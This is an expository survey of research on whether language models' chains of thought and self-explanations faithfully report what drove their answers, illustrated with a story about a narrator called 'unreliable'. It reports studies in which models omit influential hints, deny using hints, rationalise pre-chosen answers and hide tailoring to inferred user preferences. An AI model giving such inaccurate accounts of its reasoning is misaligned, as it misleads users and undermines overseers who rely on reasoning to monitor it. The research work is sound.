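Singh and colleagues want a stricter definition of introspection than access to internal states, because every answer a model gives depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody says it has introspected. They reserve the term for a second process that takes the model's own computation as its subject, and they argue that no test of outputs alone could establish this. Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma and found features that respond to injections and suppress other features that favour the answer "No". Singh and colleagues reply that such a circuit could be an ordinary anomaly detector.

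Lindsey says that his experiments don't directly demonstrate his fourth criterion, which resembles this stricter standard. He suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to examine their states. One reason is that in Opus 4.1 the bread experiment worked best in a different layer from the one where the model detected injected thoughts.

Lindsey reviews other definitions, which set different requirements. Comșa and Shanahan count an accurate report if the state it describes helped cause it, even when the model infers that state from its own transcript. Song and colleagues require the process to be more reliable than any that an outsider could carry out with the same amount of computation or less. Their definition is the most useful for a user who asks about the word "unreliable", because it requires more than the user or another model could get by reading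 the conversation. The bread experiment shows that an answer can draw on information that isn't in the transcript, but the model's answer was false, so the experiment doesn't show that the model is more reliable than an outsider.

### Reports that follow the wording

A report can also change for reasons unrelated to the state it is supposed to describe. Szeider calls his test for this *semantic invariance*, meaning that a faithful report should stay the same when only the wording around it changes. The models in his experiment rated an impossible task as less aversive after using a tool that was presented as restoring their balance but did nothing.

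In follow-up trials, a promise of relief in the tool's description was enough to lower ratings. They fell by 1.29 points even when the tool's response was neutral, about as much as when both the description and the response offered relief. In two of the four models, the effect persisted after an instruction to treat such language as cosmetic and report only on the task's progress. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", although none of the 200 runs succeeded.

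The tool's description may have changed the models' internal states. A similar test would be clearer if it asked a model to explain a word it had already written, because later text can't change the states behind that word. A user could continue copies of the same conversation with different irrelevant remarks before asking about "unreliable", such as that a friend loves stories about grief or stories with contradictions. If the model cites the brother's death after one remark and the lake ice after the other, the remarks have influenced its explanation. The user would need to run the test several times with each remark to rule out chance.

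### Tendencies that models describe correctly

Models do better in some experiments that ask about their general tendencies. Lindsey describes a study by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices. When asked to describe how they would choose between two lotteries, the models gave answers such as "Risk-seeking". Asvin G. and Lindsey note that nobody had explicitly told the models about these tendencies.

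Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested more detailed reports. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights, which set how much each attribute of an option should count. When a model chose a flat, for example, rent might count twice as much as size. The models then reported their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

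Nisbett and Bellows showed that observers can often guess the right influences from common sense. Random weights address this problem well because common sense doesn't help anyone guess a random number, so the models must have drawn on what fine-tuning had changed.

An outsider that has studied the model's behaviour might still do as well, and so might a very similar model. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did, and took this as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues reply that models generally predict similar models better, and they found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. Lindsey would call this ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

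A tendency is also easier for a model to report than the cause of one word. The weights that hold the tendency are the same when the model acts and when it describes itself, but the internal states that led to a particular "unreliable" occurred at one point in one conversation. A model that had learned to give contradictions a lot of weight might describe that habit correctly and then assume by default that it explains the word choice in its response to the drowned brother's story. If the first-person voice had actually made the word likely, that explanation would be wrong even though the model had described its habit correctly.

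## Whether reasoning written before the answer is better evidence

When a user asks why a model called the narrator "unreliable", the model writes its explanation after the word, so the explanation can't have influenced that choice, but reasoning written before the word could have. Suppose the model first wrote, "He says he never left the house, but he hears the ice under his boots." When it later reaches "the narrator is", that sentence is part of its input and may raise the probability of "unreliable", just as the story can. If the model noticed the contradiction only in its late layers, writing it down also makes it available to every layer when the model computes later words.

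A chain of thought can cause the answer, but in a given case it may not have. The model may have favoured "unreliable" before it began to reason, and would have used the word whatever the reasoning contained. The reasoning may also leave out something that affected the answer, such as a suspicious tone in the user's question. Because models learn to reason from text that people wrote or approved, the chain of thought may resemble a good critical argument more closely than it matches the computation that produced the answer.

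### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes the classic experiment from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The researchers reordered the options of the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 percent. In their reasoning, the models defended the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

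Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In these tests, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

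People who discuss a story with a model seldom tell it which interpretation to choose, but their messages may suggest one. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as whether a county should take in refugees, and supplied information about the user's preferences. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. Among answers that matched the preference, fewer chains of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the model had to infer the preference. This was true of all 15 models.

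The models could understand the implied preferences, since each of the 11 tested separately identified the preferred side more than 80 percent of the time. So if a user's earlier messages show that they like narrators with dark secrets, a model could adapt its reading without saying so in its reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second model that judged the same transcripts found more recorded decisions. An answer can also match a preference even if the preference didn't cause it, although Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue.

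Reasoning can be misleading even when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, and its reasoning compared their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often wrongly answered "no" and wrote that places on different continents can't meaningfully be compared this way. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126.

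Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one of the two questions and the errors matched its leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Reversing a question might also make a model recall different facts and reach a different answer through faithful reasoning. However, the researchers could partly detect the leaning in the models' activations before the reasoning began, which suggests that some of the reasoning justified an answer the model already favoured.

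The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they don't contradict the hint experiments. The reversed questions reveal a bias only if it is strong enough to produce contradictory answers. If a model calls nearly all first-person narrators unreliable, its readings of different stories won't contradict one another, and it can cite a real detail in each chain of thought.

### An incomplete account can still be faithful

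Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so reasoning that cites the lake ice but not the first-person voice may still be right about the ice.

They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed it. But when they replaced these failed chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one. The reasoning had therefore influenced some of the answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

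A hint can also affect the answer by changing the reasoning. Suppose a user asks, "Can we trust this man?" The model looks for contradictions, writes about the ice, and then calls the narrator unreliable. The ice did affect the choice of word, but the model looked for it because of the user's question. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that unmentioned hints changed the answer partly by changing the reasoning. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* takes Turpin and colleagues' experiment as evidence against the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The model's failure to mention a hint doesn't by itself show that the hint bypassed the reasoning, because the hint may have influenced which arguments the model wrote down.

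Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent for one model. They take this to suggest that many omissions come from limited space. But any single chain could still be unlikely to mention the hint. If each sample had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, 16 samples would include at least one mention 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.87^16). When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

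Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that incomplete explanations can still help people predict a model's behaviour. They report the same conclusion for chains of thought.

### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model would give the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning didn't determine the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question from a model with 175 billion parameters, cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left. The last column of the table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the cuts.

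| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

Removing all the reasoning changed over 60 percent of the answers to the algebra problems, but less than 10 percent on three science tasks. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy. In literary interpretation, where there is often no agreed answer to score against, reasoning might likewise affect a model's choice between "unreliable" and "grieving" without improving it.

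Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30 percent of people owned a television and 24 percent of those owned at least four. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, and the model then calculated 6 percent. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2, which shows it was clearly using the written steps. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing either.

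Larger models tended to rely less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could already answer the questions without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions how general this trend is, since Lanham and colleagues had tested only one family of models.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard questions in reasoning models. The researchers predicted two models' final answers from their activations and also interrupted the reasoning to force an answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before a reader of the reasoning could tell what it would be. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both methods started out much less accurate and improved gradually as the models reasoned.

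Reasoning written after the model has decided can still be true. While processing the story, a model might settle on "unreliable" because the narrator contradicts himself, and then give that as its reason. That sentence would name the right cause, even though deleting it wouldn't change the word the model chose. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already had a strong belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when their belief was weak.

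### What the model shows the user

A reasoning model produces two texts, the chain of thought and the response to the user, and they can differ in what they disclose. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, cites a study of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues, in which the chains of thought acknowledged influential hints 87.5 percent of the time and the responses 28.6 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the rate at which the two texts diverged ranged from 38.7 percent for hints that invited flattery to 72.2 percent for hints based on consistency. Longer reasoning didn't make them diverge less.

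In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that all five of their models could normally answer and wrote documents supporting a wrong answer to each. In multiple-choice tests, the models pointed out that the document conflicted with what they knew in only about a third of responses. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Claude noted it more often in the justification, so a model's chain of thought does not always disclose more than its justification does.

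The most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without noting any conflict. Sometimes a model pointed out the conflict and followed the document anyway, so the reason for doubt it reported did not decide its answer. In a chain of thought about the drowned brother, a model could likewise note the boots on the ice and still settle on a reading that trusts the narrator. If a user sees only that reading, the model will appear to have missed the contradiction. This is a practical problem because chat services often hide the reasoning by default, as Luo and colleagues point out.

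### The same reasoning for opposite answers

Jeripity Venkata also studied conflicts with what models had learned, testing eight models on 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In one version of the test, the user responded to a model's first answer, whether correct or incorrect, with a source that gave a different answer. In another, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

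On the obscure questions, the same model gave opposite answers in the two versions 71 times. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the reasoning, then scored how similar the remaining texts were. The average similarity was 0.784 when the answers were opposite, which is 96 percent of the 0.817 average when they matched. For unrelated questions, it was 0.140.

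In one example, a source described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this description in one version and rejected it in the other. Both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer, had discovered a famous comet and taught the guitar. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning states what the model knows about the subject, and only a small part justifies the decision.

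The similarity score makes the case look stronger than it is. Two arguments about the same astronomer will share most of their content, even if they differ in the one sentence that decides the answer. The phrases removed before scoring were also the ones in which a model would attribute its answer to the document or to its own knowledge, and that source may have been the real reason for its decision. For GPT-4o, the reasoning changed significantly along with the answer, although that result comes from only 12 pairs.

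The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident when they had known the fact beforehand, but this explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Jeripity Venkata recommends monitoring these ratings rather than the arguments. That seems too optimistic for such a weak signal, especially since Claude's ratings related to its decisions in opposite ways under the two prompts.

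A story can contradict the facts, as these documents did, but readers don't normally have to choose between the two. If a novel makes Seki a politician, he is a politician in the novel. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they gave its answer an average of 97.8 percent of the time. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found a similarly small problem when models turned structured data into text, with output scoring only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data contradicted the facts. When a different model judged the output, the measured drop was three to four times as large, which would still be modest.

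In fiction, the same clues can support different conclusions. Chains of thought leading to "unreliable" and to "grieving" could both mention the house, the ice and the drowned brother. Mentioning these details would be good evidence that the model had registered them, but would not explain why it chose one word over the other. To explain the choice, a user would need to find the step from the clues to the word, and to know whether the model would have chosen differently without that step.

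### When a model needs its reasoning

Models may not mention simple hints because they can use them without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests what happens when a model can't use a hint without writing out its reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others required work; one was an email containing a brainteaser and an instruction to add 4 to its solution.

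METR measured how much a clue required reasoning by asking the model to solve it immediately. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 percent or less, METR treated written reasoning as necessary. In 21,272 runs with such clues, only three chains of thought plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue, so by this standard the reasoning was almost always faithful.

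The standard allows a model to work through the brainteaser without admitting that it is using a clue. When METR applied a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even when the clue was complicated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on them, which may have made mentions more common.

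METR also found that reasoning can reveal that a model used a clue even when it leaves things out. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It identified 99.3 percent of the runs in which the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. It did nearly as well with simple clues that models often failed to mention. A correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious when the work shown doesn't lead to it. Interpretations of fiction are harder to check this way, because a critic can conclude that a narrator is unreliable after one sentence of reasoning without having skipped any steps.

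*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can depend on its chain of thought and still do relevant computation that it doesn't write down. For example, it may need to spell out the contradiction to reach "unreliable", while an unstated habit of using that word also makes it more likely to choose it.

### Whether interpreting a story is such a task

The available evidence suggests that much of interpretation doesn't require written reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helped substantially only with mathematics, logic and algorithms, and had limited benefit for "soft reasoning" such as common sense. The analysis covered more than 100 papers and 20 datasets, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which also describes tasks where written reasoning made performance worse. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment,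 reasoning also made the model less accurate at choosing how a text continues. None of this work tested literary interpretation, and most of it concerns older models that reasoned because a prompt told them to.

Interpretations also differ in how many steps they require. To call the man in the story unreliable, a model only has to connect two statements, and it may use the word out of habit without connecting them. To recognize the poisoning in "The Distaff Texts", it has to link a sweet residue to lead, lead to gout, and gout to the wine that Jessica serves. If it can't make all of those links while it processes the letters, it has to write some of them down, so they should appear in its reasoning.

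A user can adapt METR's measure by running the same prompt many times with reasoning switched off, on services that allow this. Suppose a model calls the narrator unreliable in 38 percent of its readings without reasoning and 40 percent with it. The chain of thought can then explain very little about how often the model uses the word "unreliable". If the model mentions the poisoning in 5 percent of readings without reasoning and 60 percent with it, the reasoning probably matters, and its account of the clues deserves more weight. The result would hold only for that model. As models learn to make more connections without writing them down, their chains of thought may reveal less about how they reached their answers.

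Switching off a model's reasoning doesn't remove every written step, because a long interpretation can itself work as a chain of thought. For example, a model might write that the narrator claims to have stayed indoors but describes the ice under his boots, and then call him "unreliable". The remark about the ice was then part of the input when the model chose that word. If the model calls him unreliable in its first sentence and mentions the ice later, the remark came too late to influence the choice. A user can ask the model to list the relevant details before it describes the narrator, although it may then choose details that suit a description it was already likely to give.

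## Testing a stated reason by changing the text

A user can check a model's explanation with a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one feature of the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The user doesn't need to see the model's reasoning or activations. For example, if the model wrote "unreliable" because the narrator contradicts himself, it should use the word less often when the contradiction is removed from the story.

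For the story about the drowned brother, the test has five steps:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction. "Because he contradicts himself in the third paragraph" implies that the word will become less common if he doesn't.
2. Edit the story so that the cited feature disappears and everything else stays as close to the original as possible. The user could replace the sound of the ice under the narrator's boots with the sound of wind in the chimney.
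3. Give the edited story to the same model in a new conversation, with the same prompt as before.
4. Repeat this many times with both versions, and count the readings that call the narrator "unreliable".
5. Make other edits for comparison. One should remove a feature that the model didn't mention, and another should change something irrelevant.

### The drowned brother, with and without the ice

Suppose the user collects 50 readings of each version and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

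| Version of the story | Readings that call the narrator "unreliable" |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 50 |
| Contradiction removed | 38 of 50 |
| First-person voice removed | 12 of 50 |

Removing the contradiction lowers the rate from 80 to 76 percent, while retelling the story in the third person lowers it to 24 percent. The model's stated reason therefore had little effect on the rate, and the narrative person, which was missing from its explanation, had a much larger effect. A critic could still cite the contradiction in the story as a good reason for the word.

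One new reading of the edited story could not have shown this, because the word is missing from 24 percent of readings of the edited story and 20 percent of readings of the original. A user who tried the edit once and saw "grieving" might conclude that the contradiction had mattered, when the sampler had drawn a different word by chance.

Even with 50 readings, the margin of error is wide. The 95 percent interval for the effect of removing the contradiction runs from a 12-point rise to a 20-point fall. For the voice edit, it runs from a 40-point fall to a 72-point fall. The user can be confident that the voice edit had the larger effect, but can't rule out that removing the contradiction also had one. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 530 readings of each version.

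The rates also give a rough answer about the reading that the user originally asked about. If removing a feature never makes the word more likely, then

*share of "unreliable" readings that needed the feature = (rate with it − rate without it) ÷ rate with it*

This is (80 − 76) ÷ 80, or 5 percent, for the contradiction and 70 percent for the voice. So there is about a 1 in 20 chance that this particular reading would not have contained the word without the contradiction, though it could be as high as 1 in 4 within the margin of error.

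The user can learn more by asking the model to explain its word each time it reads the edited story. The model can no longer cite the ice, so it might say that grief has distorted the man's memory. If the model keeps the same word but gives a new reason whenever the user removes the old one from the text, it is probably finding reasons to fit the word.

A feature can matter even if removing it barely changes the rate. Suppose the narrator also gives two different dates for the funeral. Either contradiction might be enough to make the model write "unreliable", so removing one would barely change the rate, while removing both might halve it. Before rejecting the model's explanation, the user should remove every contradiction they can find, first one at a time and then together.

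### When an edit changes more than intended

The voice edit puts the story in the third person, so the man no longer narrates it, and critics use "unreliable" mostly for narrators who are characters in their own stories. The contradiction between the house and the ice also becomes the author's inconsistency rather than a clue about the man. Part of the fall to 24 percent may therefore reflect that the word fits the edited story less well, rather than a tendency to call any first-person narrator unreliable. The edit that removes the contradiction is easier to interpret, because it keeps the first-person voice and the model still uses the word 76 percent of the time.

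Replacing the boots on the ice with wind in the chimney also removes a hint of guilt, because the boots suggest that the narrator was at the lake when his brother drowned. The user could also test a version that keeps the boots but changes the first paragraph, so that the man says he seldom left the house. If both edits lower the rate equally, the contradiction is probably responsible, but if only the first one does, the model may be responding to the hint of guilt.

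Rastogi (2026) controlled for such side effects in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were possible answers to a question, each with a short profile. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later, choosing from six candidates. It chose one and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death.

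Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence was false, but it supplied what the model had said was missing. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It didn't switch when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, or when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a film the model had never mentioned.

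The results were less clear over the whole experiment. With three models and four options per question, only the missing fact made the model choose the edited option in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. That difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The counts were 10 and 6 with three other models, and 32 and 15 when the original models had six options. Neither of these differences was significant after the correction.

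The strongest result, which was unrelated to the stated reason, came from the six-option version. The same irrelevant sentence attracted the model more often in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned (36 cases against 9). The rejected candidate was usually the model's second choice, so the model might have been easier to tip towards it. In the story, an irrelevant edit to the first paragraph is therefore a poor control for an edit to the third. The control should change the same sentence, perhaps by having the ice crack loudly instead of softly.

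Adding evidence also differs from removing it. A model that switches after reading a date of death may be using the new information sensibly, so the switch doesn't prove that the missing date caused the original rejection. Rastogi doesn't settle whether it did. In about 32 percent of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained that fact, so the stated reason was wrong before any edit.

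Counting errors can also change the result. Rastogi's program for extracting answers at first recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1 percent of the responses where an independent rule could check it. With that error, six instead of four of the twelve comparisons would have passed the correction. A user who searches readings for "unreliable" would make a similar mistake by counting "the narrator is not unreliable" as a claim that the narrator is unreliable.

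### Letting the model choose the edit

The user can also ask the model what change to the text would make it stop calling the narrator unreliable, then make that change and see whether the model was right.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested stated reasons this way in models that are now old. In one example, Llama 2 classified a job applicant as not a good fit for a senior software position. They asked it to change its answer to yes by editing at most five words of the résumé, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new session, the model's answer for the edited résumé was yes, so the explanation passed the test. They also had models list the important words in a text, or black them out, and checked whether the models could still do the task without those words.

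No kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, edited texts worked best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blacked-out texts for the larger Falcon model. Llama 2's edits were consistently faithful only on that task. Madsen and colleagues note that a failure is less informative than a success, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. They also note that a model could pass the test by imitating how people explain themselves, without any knowledge of itself.

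An edit can change the model's answer and still explain little about it. If the model says it would trust a narrator who spoke in the third person, never contradicted himself and had three witnesses, it is probably right, but the user won't learn which of those changes mattered. The most informative edit is both *valid*, meaning it changes the model's answer, and *minimal*, meaning no smaller edit would change it.

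It is hard to find the smallest edit to a story that changes a model's answer, so Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used simple tables of data in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one and find exactly where it changed. They tested seven models on this task and on similar ones about house prices and heart disease.

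When asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid change every time, but overshot the nearest valid one by 16 to 50 percent of the full range of the data, depending on the task. When asked what would make it price a house above $1.5 million, in 46 percent of cases it chose the largest house available, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

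When asked for the smallest change, the models often made changes too small to alter their answers. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 percent. The changes that did work were close to minimal, but no model found an exact minimum more than 32 percent of the time on any task. If models explain stories in the same way, a model might write that it would call the narrator reliable without the boots on the ice, but still call him unreliable in 38 of 50 readings after they are removed.

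Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause in 30 chains of thought from one reasoning model. The model measured the size of its changes correctly, but it never tried to work out how it would respond to the new data, and wrote as if the prediction came from another model that it couldn't consult. When they told it to predict its own answers step by step, validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. They suggest that ordinary training does little to reward a model for learning how it would behave in a different conversation.

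### Whether larger models do better

Larger models are better at finding an edit that changes their own answer, at least for some tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and pairs of sentences by how one relates to the other. It then edited each text as little as possible to reverse its answer, and classified the edited version.

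With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that reversed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. That trend can't continue for long, because going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add more than 70 points. The larger models also more often edited the words that people had marked as evidence.

This seems to conflict with the study of tables, where more capable models had no clear advantage. But the tasks differ in how precisely a model has to predict its own judgement. It can reverse its judgement of a film review by changing "terrible" to "great", without predicting exactly where that judgement would change. It does need to predict that point to find the smallest change in a house's floor area that would alter its answer. Explaining "unreliable" could resemble either task, depending on whether the judgement rests on one contradiction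 or on many details together.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence before making the edit. The edits became smaller and better matched the evidence people identified, but they were less likely to reverse the model's answer. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful. A user who asks a model to quote the decisive sentence before it explains why it used the word "unreliable" might get the same result.

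In another kind of test, a researcher first inserts a word into a text and then checks the model's explanation. If the model's answer changes, its explanation should mention the word. In the simplest version, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire text as its explanation, since that always includes the inserted word. A model that gives ten reasons for calling a narrator unreliable also has a better chance of mentioning the word than one that gives a single reason.

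*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the correlation between whether a model mentions an inserted word and whether that word influences its answer. In an invented example, 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. If the model mentions 15 of those 20 and 15 of the other 80, the correlation is about 0.49. A model that mentions all 100 gets a perfect score on the simple test but shows no correlation.

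They applied this measure to 62 models, with 20,000 insertions on each of three tasks, and larger models again did better. Training models to follow instructions did not consistently help. It often changed the length of the explanations, and longer explanations mentioned more of both the influential and the irrelevant words.

### Whether an explanation helps people predict the model

These tests judge an explanation by one edit at a time, or by whether it names one word. An explanation can fail them and still tell people something useful about how the model decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues measured that usefulness as *simulatability*, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

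The model under test might read a description of a patient, predict whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the observer, then reads a description of a similar patient and predicts what the first model will answer. The observer does this once with only the first model's original answer, and once with the explanation as well. If the explanation cited the patient's age as decisive, the observer should predict a different answer for a much younger patient.

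The measure is called *normalised simulatability gain*:

*gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 points of error, which is a gain of 30 percent. A gain of 100 percent means observers make no mistakes with the explanations, zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative number means they mislead.

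The choice of new inputs matters as much as the formula. Random insertions often produce nonsense, and inputs that are too different test what the observer knows about the world. For example, a model might say that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explain its answer by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, employee turnover and moral dilemmas.

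They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Explanations from all 18 helped the observers, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent, and in the best cases removed about a third of their errors. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, and Gemma 3 showed a similar trend, but size made no clear difference among the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models. Size may therefore help mainly up to a fairly modest level of ability.

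The observers might have benefited from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. The researchers checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
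| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were slightly better than an outside model's, and this held in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. The experiments on job applicants introduced this comparison. Some of the advantage may come from the models' chains of thought, which the outside model couldn't see, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write chains of thought.

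The advantage is real but small. Explanations from models in other families provided 88 to 95 percent as much gain, so a model that saw only the question and the answer could supply most of what made the explanations useful. The result also doesn't show how a model explaining its own answers supplies the rest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest it might examine its own reasoning or might have learned facts about itself in training.

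### Explanations that mislead every observer

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them mislead observers. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the lowest rate of the ten models for which the paper lists results.

In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained, without mentioning gender, that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

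The principle sounds reasonable, and nobody could have discovered the problem from the first answer alone. But concealed bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. In the income task, explanations misled observers more often when the new person's education or occupation was different, but not when their race or sex was. The researchers think models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

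Gains also varied by subject, from 42.8 percent for diabetes to 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. Literary judgements may be closer to the dilemmas, since they involve values and rarely have an agreed answer, but nobody tested that. The measure works on fixed choices, and the researchers describe extending it to free text as an open problem. A user can avoid part of that problem by asking a yes-or-no question about a reading, such as whether it describes the narrator as "unreliable".

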